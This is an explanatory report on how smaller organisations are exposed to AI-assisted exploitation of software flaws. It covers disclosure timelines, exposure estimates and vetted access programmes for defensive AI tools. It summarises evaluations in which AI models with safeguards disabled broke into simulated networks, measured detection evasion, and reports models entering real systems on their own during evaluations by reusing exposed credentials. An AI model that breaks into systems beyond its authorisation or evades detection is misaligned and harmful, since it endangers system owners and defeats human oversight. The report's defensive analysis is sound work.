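# How mid-tier SaaS vendors, public bodies, open-source maintainers and industrial operators are exposed to AI-driven exploitation, and how they can be supported

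## Which organisations are exposed, and how a software flaw reaches them

Almost every program contains mistakes, and some of them let a person do things the program's owner never intended, such as reading other people's records or running commands on someone else's computer. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, or flaw, and a working method of using it is called an exploit. Criminals and intelligence services look for flaws so they can break in, while researchers and software companies look for them so they can fix them. This work used to need scarce specialists and a lot of time. AI models now do much of it faster and more cheaply. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a reported drop from months to hours.

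AI companies offered their strongest models for this work first to large technology firms. Four other kinds of organisation face the same attackers with less help. Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, look after software that anyone can use for free. Mid-tier software-as-a-service (SaaS) vendors run software for many customers over the internet with only a small security team. Public bodies include councils and hospitals. Industrial operators run pumps, turbines and production lines. Their exposure is easiest to see by following a single flaw from discovery to repair.

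### Five steps from finding to installing

Developers assemble most programs from libraries, which are parts that other people wrote for reuse. For example, two volunteers might maintain an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Each compressed file begins with a number for how much memory its contents will need. If the library never checks that number, an attacker can put in a false one to overwrite neighbouring memory and, with enough care, make the computer run the attacker's own instructions.

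Many different organisations use the library. A SaaS vendor that processes expense claims uses it to open zipped receipts, on servers that hold every customer's data. A council's planning system, bought from a supplier nine years ago, uses it to open architects' drawings, though the council's IT staff have probably never heard of it. In a factory, it is part of the program that engineers use to load instructions onto the controllers of a production line. Those controllers are operational technology (OT), which are computers that control physical equipment. All three are downstream organisations, meaning that they depend on software that others wrote and must wait for other people's fixes or install them.

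CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated the handling of flaws since 1988, divides the process into six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Combining its reporting phase with discovery leaves five steps.

**Finding.** A researcher, a user or an AI agent notices the unchecked number and reports it privately to the maintainers. But many maintainers have little or no time to draw up a plan for such reports, so finders get no directions on where to send them, as Bertucio, Robinson and Wheeler explained when the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released its advice on the subject. If an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it before anyone has disclosed or fixed it, it is a zero-day.

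**Verifying.** In triage, the maintainers check whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious. CNCF's *Handling vulnerability reports recipe card* (2026), written for small open-source projects, puts triage before any repair work because many reports describe ordinary bugs with no security consequences. In the invented case, one volunteer builds a file with a false number and sees it crash the library. Working out whether an attacker could do more than cause a crash is harder, and may take days of evening work.

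**Fixing.** The missing check might be three lines of code, but the work around it takes time. A project may have to repair several supported versions (as many as four for Django, a widely used web framework), write an explanation, obtain an identifier for the flaw and coordinate with the Linux distributions that package the software. The project's few staff or volunteers do all this in private, so they cannot ask the wider community for help. *How to report a security issue in an open source project* gives these as the reasons finders customarily allow about three months before going public, though people in the field disagree about that figure.

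**Releasing.** The maintainers publish the repaired version with an advisory and a CVE record, a public entry that gives the vulnerability a standard identifier. Some projects give advance notice to people on an embargo list, and OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* includes setting one up among its preparations. A district council is unlikely to be on such a list. Some projects also release a repair without marking it as a security fix, which causes problems downstream, according to GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure*. People downstream then have no reason to think the update is urgent.

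**Installing.** The maintainers cannot install the new library for anyone. The SaaS vendor rebuilds its product with it and puts the result on its servers, which protects every customer at once without their having to do anything. The council has to wait for its supplier to put the new library into the planning system, test the result and issue an update, assuming that the supplier still supports a nine-year-old version. The factory also has to wait for its software supplier, and then for a planned stop in production.

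This sequence gives three measures of time. Remediation time runs from public disclosure until the fix is installed on a given system. Time to exploit runs from disclosure to the first known use of the flaw in an attack, and is negative for a zero-day. The exposure window is the period in which attackers can exploit the flaw and the organisation has not yet removed it. The window might close in a day for the expense-claims company, but it could stay open at the council for months after the two volunteers have finished their work.

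### What AI speeds up, and why a fix also informs attackers

Attackers look for targets, find a weakness, build or obtain an exploit, get in, and then steal data or do damage. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as particularly good at finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and some they had not planted. AI also helps with weaponisation, which means turning knowledge of a vulnerability into a usable exploit.

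In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack carried out from start to finish by an AI system alone. When AI systems attempted long attacks in research settings, they lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from simple errors. By December that description was out of date, at least for test networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

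The test was easier for the attacker than many real networks would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber security, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The agency also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards. The second judgement matters more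 for small organisations, which are less likely to have hardened networks.

AI also changes what happens when a fix is released, because the fix shows where the flaw was. With open-source software, anyone can compare the old code with the new. In the invented case, they would see three added lines that check a number, which is close to a description of the attack. Commercial software usually arrives as machine code, which is much harder to read, and that used to slow attackers down. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested AI agents on machine code alone. The agents produced an input that triggered the flaw in 88% of tasks with OpenAI's Codex, 85% with Claude Code and 64% with Kimi Code. Complete exploits were much rarer, at 20%, 6% and 0%. Many failed attempts only caused a crash, and access to the repaired version helped the agents towards a working exploit. Codex was running GPT-5.6, which is from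 the same generation as the model that failed AISI's test, so 20% is probably a low estimate for the best models of December 2026.

Coordinated disclosure ensures that a fix exists by the time the details of a flaw are public, which protects people who can install it promptly. For others, as the *CERT Guide to CVD* acknowledges, wider knowledge of a flaw can increase the attackers' advantage. Withholding fixes would not solve this, because the flaw would remain and somebody else might find it.

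So far, AI's effect on exploitation is clearer in tests than in incident counts. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported the NCSC's finding that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and tricking people. Organisations that are slow to install fixes were already exposed before AI. AI also lets more attackers exploit the delay, and do so sooner.

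### The NCSC's 2025 forecast of a divide

The NCSC had predicted something like this in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, so it concluded that a "digital divide" would almost certainly open up. Some systems would keep up with attackers who use AI, while a large share of the rest would be easier to break into. On the British government's probability scale, "almost certainly" means roughly 95% or more and "remote chance" means roughly 5% or less.

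The agency's press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, described a divide between *organisations* that keep pace and those that fall behind. The assessment itself describes a divide between *systems*, which is more useful for judging a particular case because one organisation can be on both sides. A council, for example, may have email that a large cloud company updates every week and a planning system that nobody has updated since 2019.

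In this forecast, made in spring 2025, the NCSC considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. AISI's result makes that judgement look much less safe, though it does not refute it, because it comes from a laboratory. In December 2026 the NCSC told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely out of date, which also applies to its own forecast. In later assessments, it expects attackers to be using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

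### Two tests, and the four kinds of organisation

An organisation is exposed if it meets two conditions: it lacks the strongest defensive tools or cannot use them, and it or its users suffer when an attacker exploits a flaw. These conditions are a better guide than size alone. A large cloud provider has a great deal to lose, but it does not meet the first condition because it has the tools and the staff to use them. A hobby project that nobody else runs does not meet the second.

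Even with free access to the best model, an organisation may be unable to make good use of AI flaw-finding. A team that can repair ten flaws a month gains little from a list of four hundred. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC advises that AI flaw-finding works only for organisations with the processes and resources to manage what it finds, and that sending source code to an outside AI provider can create confidentiality and compliance risks. Bengio and colleagues write that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to assure their quality, while attackers can tolerate tools that often fail.

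Open-source maintainers meet the tools test mainly because they lack time. Volunteer hours do not grow with the number of reports, so maintainers fall behind. Under the harm test, their users suffer most of the damage. The two volunteers with the unpacking library would lose some sleep and perhaps some reputation, while the council could lose its residents' personal data. Because the people best placed to prevent the damage bear little of it, it is hard to rely on ordinary incentives to solve the problem.

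A mid-tier SaaS vendor has paid staff and may well be able to buy a good AI tool. It falls behind because its customers share one system, so a few security people have to protect them all. Sharing a system let the expense-claims company repair everything in a day, but it would also let an attacker reach every customer's data through one zipped receipt, harming both the company and its customers.

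Public bodies fall behind on updates because they run old systems on budgets fixed in advance, so an urgent replacement partway through the year has to compete for money with work already planned. Some of these systems are out of support, and Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in a passage quoted in Check Point's *The NCSC patch wave is coming* that such technology "can't receive updates". Residents and patients bear much of the harm, and they can rarely switch to another provider.

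Industrial operators find it hard to install updates because their equipment must keep running. Stopping a production line costs money, and stopping a water pump may cut off a town's water. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC singled out operational technology with lower levels of security as a likely place for the threat to grow. A successful attack can harm the operator, its customers and, where the equipment is dangerous, people nearby.

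These groups overlap. A municipal water company is both a public body and an industrial operator, and it probably buys some of its software from a mid-tier SaaS vendor. Many SaaS vendors employ people who maintain open-source libraries. Not every member of a group meets both tests. Some open-source projects have full-time engineers paid by large companies, and some ministries and power companies have better security teams than most private firms. The type of organisation suggests where to look for the bottleneck, but whether there is one has to be checked for each organisation, and often for each system.

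## Estimating how long an organisation stays exposed

Nobody knows in advance when attackers will start using a flaw or when an organisation will finish removing it, but a rough estimate of the exposure window can show whether the maintainers, the supplier or the organisation itself causes most of the delay. This helps direct support to the right place, because money spent on a council's IT team does little if the council is waiting for its supplier.

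### The calculation

The clock starts on the day of public disclosure, and every quantity is in days:

exposed days = max(0, fix + integration + installation − time to exploit)

*Fix* is the time until the maintainers release a repaired version, which is usually zero after coordinated disclosure. *Integration* is the time a supplier then needs to put the repaired version into its own product. *Installation is* the time the organisation then takes to get the new version running, including any days before somebody notices the update. The remediation time is the sum of these three. The "max(0, …)" turns a negative result into zero, so an organisation that installs the fix three days before the first known attack has no exposed days.

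A zero-day has a negative time to exploit, so subtracting it makes the estimated exposure longer. If attackers started a week before disclosure and the organisation finished installing the fix ten days after it, the organisation was exposed for 10 − (−7) = 17 days. The first seven days came before it could have known about the flaw, so installing the fix faster could not have avoided them.

The result does not measure how likely an organisation is to be attacked. The first known attack may hit a bank on another continent, and the council may be attacked months later or never. Attackers may also have used the flaw before anybody noticed. The risk depends heavily on whether attackers can reach the system, as Elze (2026) argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, published on the site of the security company TrustedSec. A flaw in an internet-facing server gives an attacker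 a direct way in, but many other flaws are useful only to someone already inside. Sixty exposed days on a public website are therefore much more worrying than sixty on a workstation that outsiders cannot reach.

### One library flaw in three organisations

Suppose the two volunteers who maintain the unpacking library release their fix on the day of disclosure, and the first known attack comes five days later. All the inputs in the table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to add up. The five days match a published median, discussed below.

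| Days | SaaS vendor | Council | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integration (assumed) | 1 | 45 | 30 |
| Installation (assumed) | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| Remediation time | 1 | 59 | 120 |
| **Exposed days if the first attack comes:** | | | |
| 5 days after disclosure | 0 | 54 | 115 |
| on the day of disclosure | 1 | 59 | 120 |
| 7 days before disclosure | 8 | 66 | 127 |
| 5 days after disclosure, with installation time halved | 0 | 47 | 70 |

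The SaaS vendor rebuilds its product within a day and is never exposed. The council's supplier takes 45 days to test and issue an update, and the council's staff need another two weeks to install it, so the council is exposed for 0 + 45 + 14 − 5 = 54 days. The plant gets its update sooner but has to wait three months for a planned stop in production.

If attackers are faster and the first attack comes on the day of disclosure, the SaaS vendor's exposure rises from zero to one day. The council's rises from 54 days to 59, an increase of about 9%, and the plant's rises by only about 4%. The delay before the first attack protected organisations that install patches quickly, but it gave slow installers little protection, so they lose little when it disappears. For them, the greater danger is that more attackers can use the flaw during a period of exposure that was already long.

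Halving the installation time saves the plant 45 days but the council only seven, because most of the council's delay is at its supplier. Even if the council's staff installed the update on the day it arrived, the council would still be exposed for 40 days. If the supplier took 15 days instead of 45, and the council still took two weeks to install the update, it would be exposed for 24 days. In this example, someone who wanted to help the council should start with its supplier.

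The SaaS vendor's estimate of zero days could also easily rise. If the only engineer who handles library updates is away for two weeks, the calculation becomes 14 + 1 − 5, and every customer is exposed for ten days.

An organisation can sometimes end its exposure without a fix. If the council takes the planning system off the internet on day three, the calculation uses three days instead of the 59-day remediation time, and the estimated exposure falls to zero for attackers who have no other way into the network. Architects can't submit drawings online while the system is disconnected.

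An organisation can base its estimate on real dates from three or four old flaws in a product it uses. Advisories show when each flaw was disclosed, the supplier's release notes show when the fix came out, and the organisation's own change records show when it was installed. A supplier that took six weeks to release a fix last year probably won't take three days this year. KBY Technologies expects boards to start asking how long their organisations take to fix internet-facing systems after a patch comes out, and recommends measuring this before they ask.

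### What the published figures measure

The time to exploit is the one input an organisation can't get from its own records or its suppliers'. It has to come from companies that investigate or track attacks. Mandiant and Rapid7, which publish two of the best-known figures, measured different things. Mandiant puts the time to exploit at about minus seven days, while Rapid7 reports a median of plus five days.

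*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to exploitation of the flaw is −7 days, meaning that exploitation starts on average a week before the patch. A patch's release often but not always coincides with disclosure. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The annual report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for paying clients.

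The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a public list, kept by the American cyber security agency CISA, of flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. Rapid7, which sells vulnerability management software, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

Within Rapid7's data, the mean is nearly six times the median. Half of the flaws reached the list within five days, but some took so long that they pulled the average up to four weeks, so the median is the better guide to what usually happens.

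Mandiant's mean is probably pulled in the other direction. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers first used five flaws at −60, −10, 1, 4 and 30 days from the patch. The mean is −7, but the median is 1, and attackers used three of the five flaws only after a patch was available. A mean of −7 is equally compatible with most exploited flaws being zero-days, so the mean alone doesn't show whether exploitation usually starts before or after a patch. The newsletter Analytics Drift nevertheless takes it to mean that attackers deploy exploits before patches exist, and infers that most organisations have a defensive model designed for conditions that no longer exist.

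Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. At least two groups used the Microsoft flaw before there was a patch, and three more used it afterwards. Prompt patching therefore still protected an organisation from the later groups, provided the earlier ones had not already got in.

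Both averages also leave out every flaw that nobody has attacked, because those flaws have no time-to-exploit to measure. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and put the exploitation rate at 0.8% of disclosures. The five-day median therefore covers fewer than one flaw in a hundred, and it measures how soon attackers use those flaws, not how likely they are to use a new one. A council that treats every new flaw as a five-day emergency will exhaust its staff on flaws that no attacker ever uses, but it often can't tell in advance which ones those are.

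Rapid7's five-day figure also overestimates the time to exploit. CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has detected and confirmed an attack, which can be any number of days after the attack itself. This is the main reason for rerunning the estimate assuming an attack on the day of disclosure.

Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of organisations either. Technology companies accounted for 17% of its 2025 investigations and financial firms for 14.6%. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes the sample as investigations of *targeted* attacks. Spies who have spent months preparing to break into a particular company are more likely to use a zero-day than criminals who scan the internet for unpatched systems. The minus-seven figure may therefore fit a defence contractor much better than a district council.

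Both companies sell protection against the problem they are measuring. This may influence which numbers they emphasise, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Rapid7 introduces its figures with the claim that "the predictive window has collapsed" and that what took weeks now takes days, or sometimes minutes, but its own mean is still four weeks.

Secondary pages also repeat a figure of ten hours for the time to exploit, which some credit to Mandiant and others to Synack, a security-testing company. Neither Kutscher's summary nor the executive edition of Mandiant's report contains it. The closest figure in them is the median time between a first break-in and the intruders handing their access to a second criminal group, which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That drop is a good reason to take small alerts seriously, but the figure doesn't measure how quickly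 attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw. Ten hours may be about right for some flaws, but it shouldn't go into an estimate while its sample and definition are unknown.

A single value for the time to exploit would suggest more precision than anyone has. Running the estimate with all three values in the table (−7, 0 and 5) is safer and shows whether the choice changes the decision. It hardly does for the council and the plant, but it can determine whether the SaaS vendor relies on a quick update alone or also has to check for intruders who got in before the update.

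### How much of the speed is due to AI

Most of the fall in Mandiant's series happened before AI could have caused it. The mean dropped from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Elze offers other explanations for the shrinking window, including published demonstration exploits, ready-made attack tools, easier reverse engineering and a growing number of researchers.

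AI may have contributed to the further drop in 2025, but Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Its investigators did find attackers using AI. Some malware queried a language model while running to help it avoid detection. One credential-stealing program looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and used one to search for developers' access tokens. Attackers also used language models to research targets and make phishing messages more personal. These uses mostly speed up things attackers were already doing.

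In the summer of 2026, according to Martin, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real-world systems by themselves during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents were not criminal attacks, but in them capable models used an easy way in when there was one.

#### From weak test networks to a hardened one

Controlled tests show a much steeper change than recorded attacks do. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release, became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,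 Claude Opus 4.6.

That network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but this gave industrial operators little reassurance, because the model got stuck on the network's ordinary office IT before it reached the industrial equipment.

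In December, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened network called Zero Energy, which largely answers the objection that the networks in these tests were too easy. Zero Energy has separate account systems for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, along with encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. According to Zorz, the models started with a network connection and no credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. KBY Technologies counts 23 successful runs by the two models, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

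AISI gives other caveats besides the missing security staff and the accidental head start. It had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, and the machines lacked the most recent patches. The network was also small and tidy, with no cloud services or real users. It is hard to know whether this made the attack easier or harder. A large network gives a model more chances to get lost, but it also tends to contain weaknesses that help an attacker, such as forgotten accounts, machines that nobody maintains, and old systems like the council's nine-year-old planning system.

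Detection may be the biggest remaining obstacle for these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model, and did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The NCSC similarly thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable. But someone has to be watching, and few councils have security staff on duty overnight. The fastest run on Zero Energy would fit between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

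#### When ordinary attackers get these abilities

AISI tested models with the safeguards disabled, and criminals can't simply rent those versions. But they can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run and modify. Users can often remove the safeguards, and the developers can't monitor how the models are used or recall downloaded copies.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the strongest closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On whole-network attacks it got about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. A long attack run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

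AISI warns that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models will probably reach capabilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test during 2027. A council that starts replacing its planning system today may well still be running the old one by then.

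#### Old routes, used more often

Elze thinks that much of this attention is misplaced and that most organisations are breached in the familiar ways the NCSC found in its annual review, such as stolen credentials, phishing and known flaws. A ransomware gang that can buy a password doesn't need a new exploit. Elze accepts that Mythos is very good at finding flaws and helping to write exploits, but expects it mainly to make existing weaknesses more damaging, above all the delay between a patch's release and its installation.

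Mandiant's data support much of this. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions in which investigators could identify the route. The exposure estimate doesn't cover the other two thirds or so, which include voice phishing at 11% and access left over from an earlier compromise at 10%. An organisation with zero exposed days can still lose its data if its help desk resets a password for an attacker over the phone.

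Elze's argument is weaker on zero-days. Elze says they are not the main reason most defenders are losing, which may be true but fits poorly with the list of flaws Mandiant encountered most often. Elze was also writing in April, when no model had publicly beaten a hardened test network. The claim about where most harm comes from has held up since then, but after December it looks less certain that the difficulties of a particular target will keep holding AI back.

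Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, makes a similar diagnosis but draws a more alarming conclusion. He attributes the coming risk to long-tolerated vulnerabilities that people can now find and exploit at enormous scale, rather than to new kinds of attack invented by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software makers are finding these vulnerabilities too. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

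When flaws are disclosed more often, an organisation has more of them open at once, which the estimate for a single flaw doesn't capture. The average number open is roughly the organisation's remediation time divided by the number of days between disclosures. With a remediation time of 59 days and one relevant flaw a month, the council has about two open at any moment. If AI-assisted research raises that to one every five days, it has about twelve, even though neither the council nor its supplier has become slower. Attackers will probably never target most of the twelve, but they can study the published fix for each one.

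According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC asked organisations in its December 2026 post to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". That makes sense if the time to exploit is close to zero, and the SaaS vendor could perhaps manage it, but the council has nothing to install for the first 45 days. The NCSC's other advice is more useful to the council. It recommends removing internet access from anything that doesn't need it, putting much of the rest behind a login system or private network, and planning to replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until those systems are replaced or disconnected, the NCSC says, their owners should assume that attackers may already be inside.

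## Checking which defensive AI tools an organisation can get

AI tools can help an organisation find and fix flaws sooner, but only if four conditions are met. The company that makes the tool has to accept the organisation as a user. The organisation has to be able to pay for the tool, have staff who can run it and judge the results, and have the power to act on what they find. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) name the first three conditions in *Sovereign by necessity?*, where they write that the advantage goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the most capable systems.

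It is worth checking first whether an organisation can scan and change its software, because the check is free and may rule a tool out. A council that buys its planning system usually has no source code to scan and no right to change it, so a code scanner can't help with that system. Organisations that own their code can still be slow to fix it. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, says a flaw takes minutes to days to discover, and a patch takes 20 to 70 days to develop, test and approve.

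### How access widened during 2026

Eligibility was the hardest barrier in the spring. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

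About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing on 2 June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting organisations by that measure is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it shuts out a district council or a small software company, however weak its defences are. Such organisations could benefit only when a Glasswing partner repaired software they used.

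Since 21 August, customers on Claude's Enterprise plan have been able to run the newer Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests patches. They receive findings and proposed fixes but can't give the model their own instructions, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model.

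Direct access widened on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members moved to the top tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Mythos models had been open to about 50 chosen organisations, and within six months individual volunteers could apply to use them.

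### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders cyber capabilities that an AI company blocks for ordinary users. Its tiers differ mainly in how much simulated attacking they allow. Penetration testers and red teams attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood in early December.

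| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Individuals and organisations, including maintainers and infrastructure operators | Organisations only: testing firms and in-house or government red teams | Organisations only: teams authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| **Allowed work** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
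| **Proof required** | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, basic login and key controls | Stricter controls, including background checks, plus evidence of the team's credentials | Still stricter controls, authority to test such systems, and examples of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| **User limit** | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| **Target wait** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No target |

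Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure. Running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an operator for Specialized Access, the top tier, and Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government. A water company that wants help reading alerts or checking a reported flaw should therefore apply for the lowest tier, where it may get an answer in two days.

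Applicants for Red Team Access need much more evidence. An in-house team needs proof of a working security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. It also has to name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show certificates, public research or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. If an organisation hires outside testers, the testing firm should apply.

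From 15 December 2026, Defense Access users will need a phishing-resistant login, typically a passkey or hardware key that won't work on a fake website. Anthropic will also stop accepting static or long-lived API keys for this tier. An API key is a kind of password that lets a program use the model, and it works for anyone who copies it. Until that date, Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days.

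Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement. An identity service the organisation already runs confirms which program is calling, and Anthropic returns a token that expires within minutes. GitHub Actions, Microsoft Entra ID and Amazon's cloud identity service all work. A software company almost certainly has one of these. A small utility may have one too, but no staff who know how to connect it.

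An applicant that meets all these conditions can still be refused. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists other grounds, including a legal environment in which someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so a SaaS vendor that sells mostly to police forces may find it harder to get access. A rejected organisation can reapply after seven days.

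The programme also requires users to let Anthropic retain their data, unless they have an exemption. A hospital or vendor whose contracts forbid this should resolve the conflict before anyone uploads code or logs.

### What OpenAI and Google require

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it calls Daybreak Access, has two levels above ordinary use that require approval. Daybreak Blue makes several general models less likely to refuse defensive work such as triage and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security and covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. The newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. The two models that broke into AISI's hardened test network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their ordinary safeguards under Blue, according to OpenAI.

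Blue changes little for work that resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test using requests such as chaining exploits and bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. A team that has to prove a flaw is exploitable will quickly notice the difference between Blue and Red, though one that mostly reviews code and investigates alerts may never notice it.

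Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. The August announcement had offered both levels to approved individuals, so applicants may want to check the current terms on the day they apply.

An organisation's workspace or account owner has to submit the application and may have to complete a business identity check. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires single sign-on for Red, so that staff use one centrally managed login. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator has to switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and the organisation may use it only for internal security work.

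Google has a single restricted programme, Fairwind, launched on 2 September. It offers a security model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, inside CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches. The programme gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators and core technology platforms, and had more than 650 partners at launch, according to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

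Organisations apply to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* through their Google Cloud account team. Under the program's terms, Google runs background checks on applicants and requires phishing-resistant login. Applicants may give access only to internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and must track how employees use it. Restricting access to these teams is awkward for small organisations, because a council whose two IT staff also handle general IT support may not have one. Google promises an answer "as soon as we can" but gives no target date.

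### What organisations can use without vetting

Most defensive work on an organisation's own code needs no special approval. Anthropic lets any user of its public models look for flaws in their own source code, patch known issues and sort security alerts, though its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm an exploit. As jakubfras points out in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, OpenAI's tool for finding and patching flaws, Codex Security, is also available outside the enterprise programme to people who want to scan code they own.

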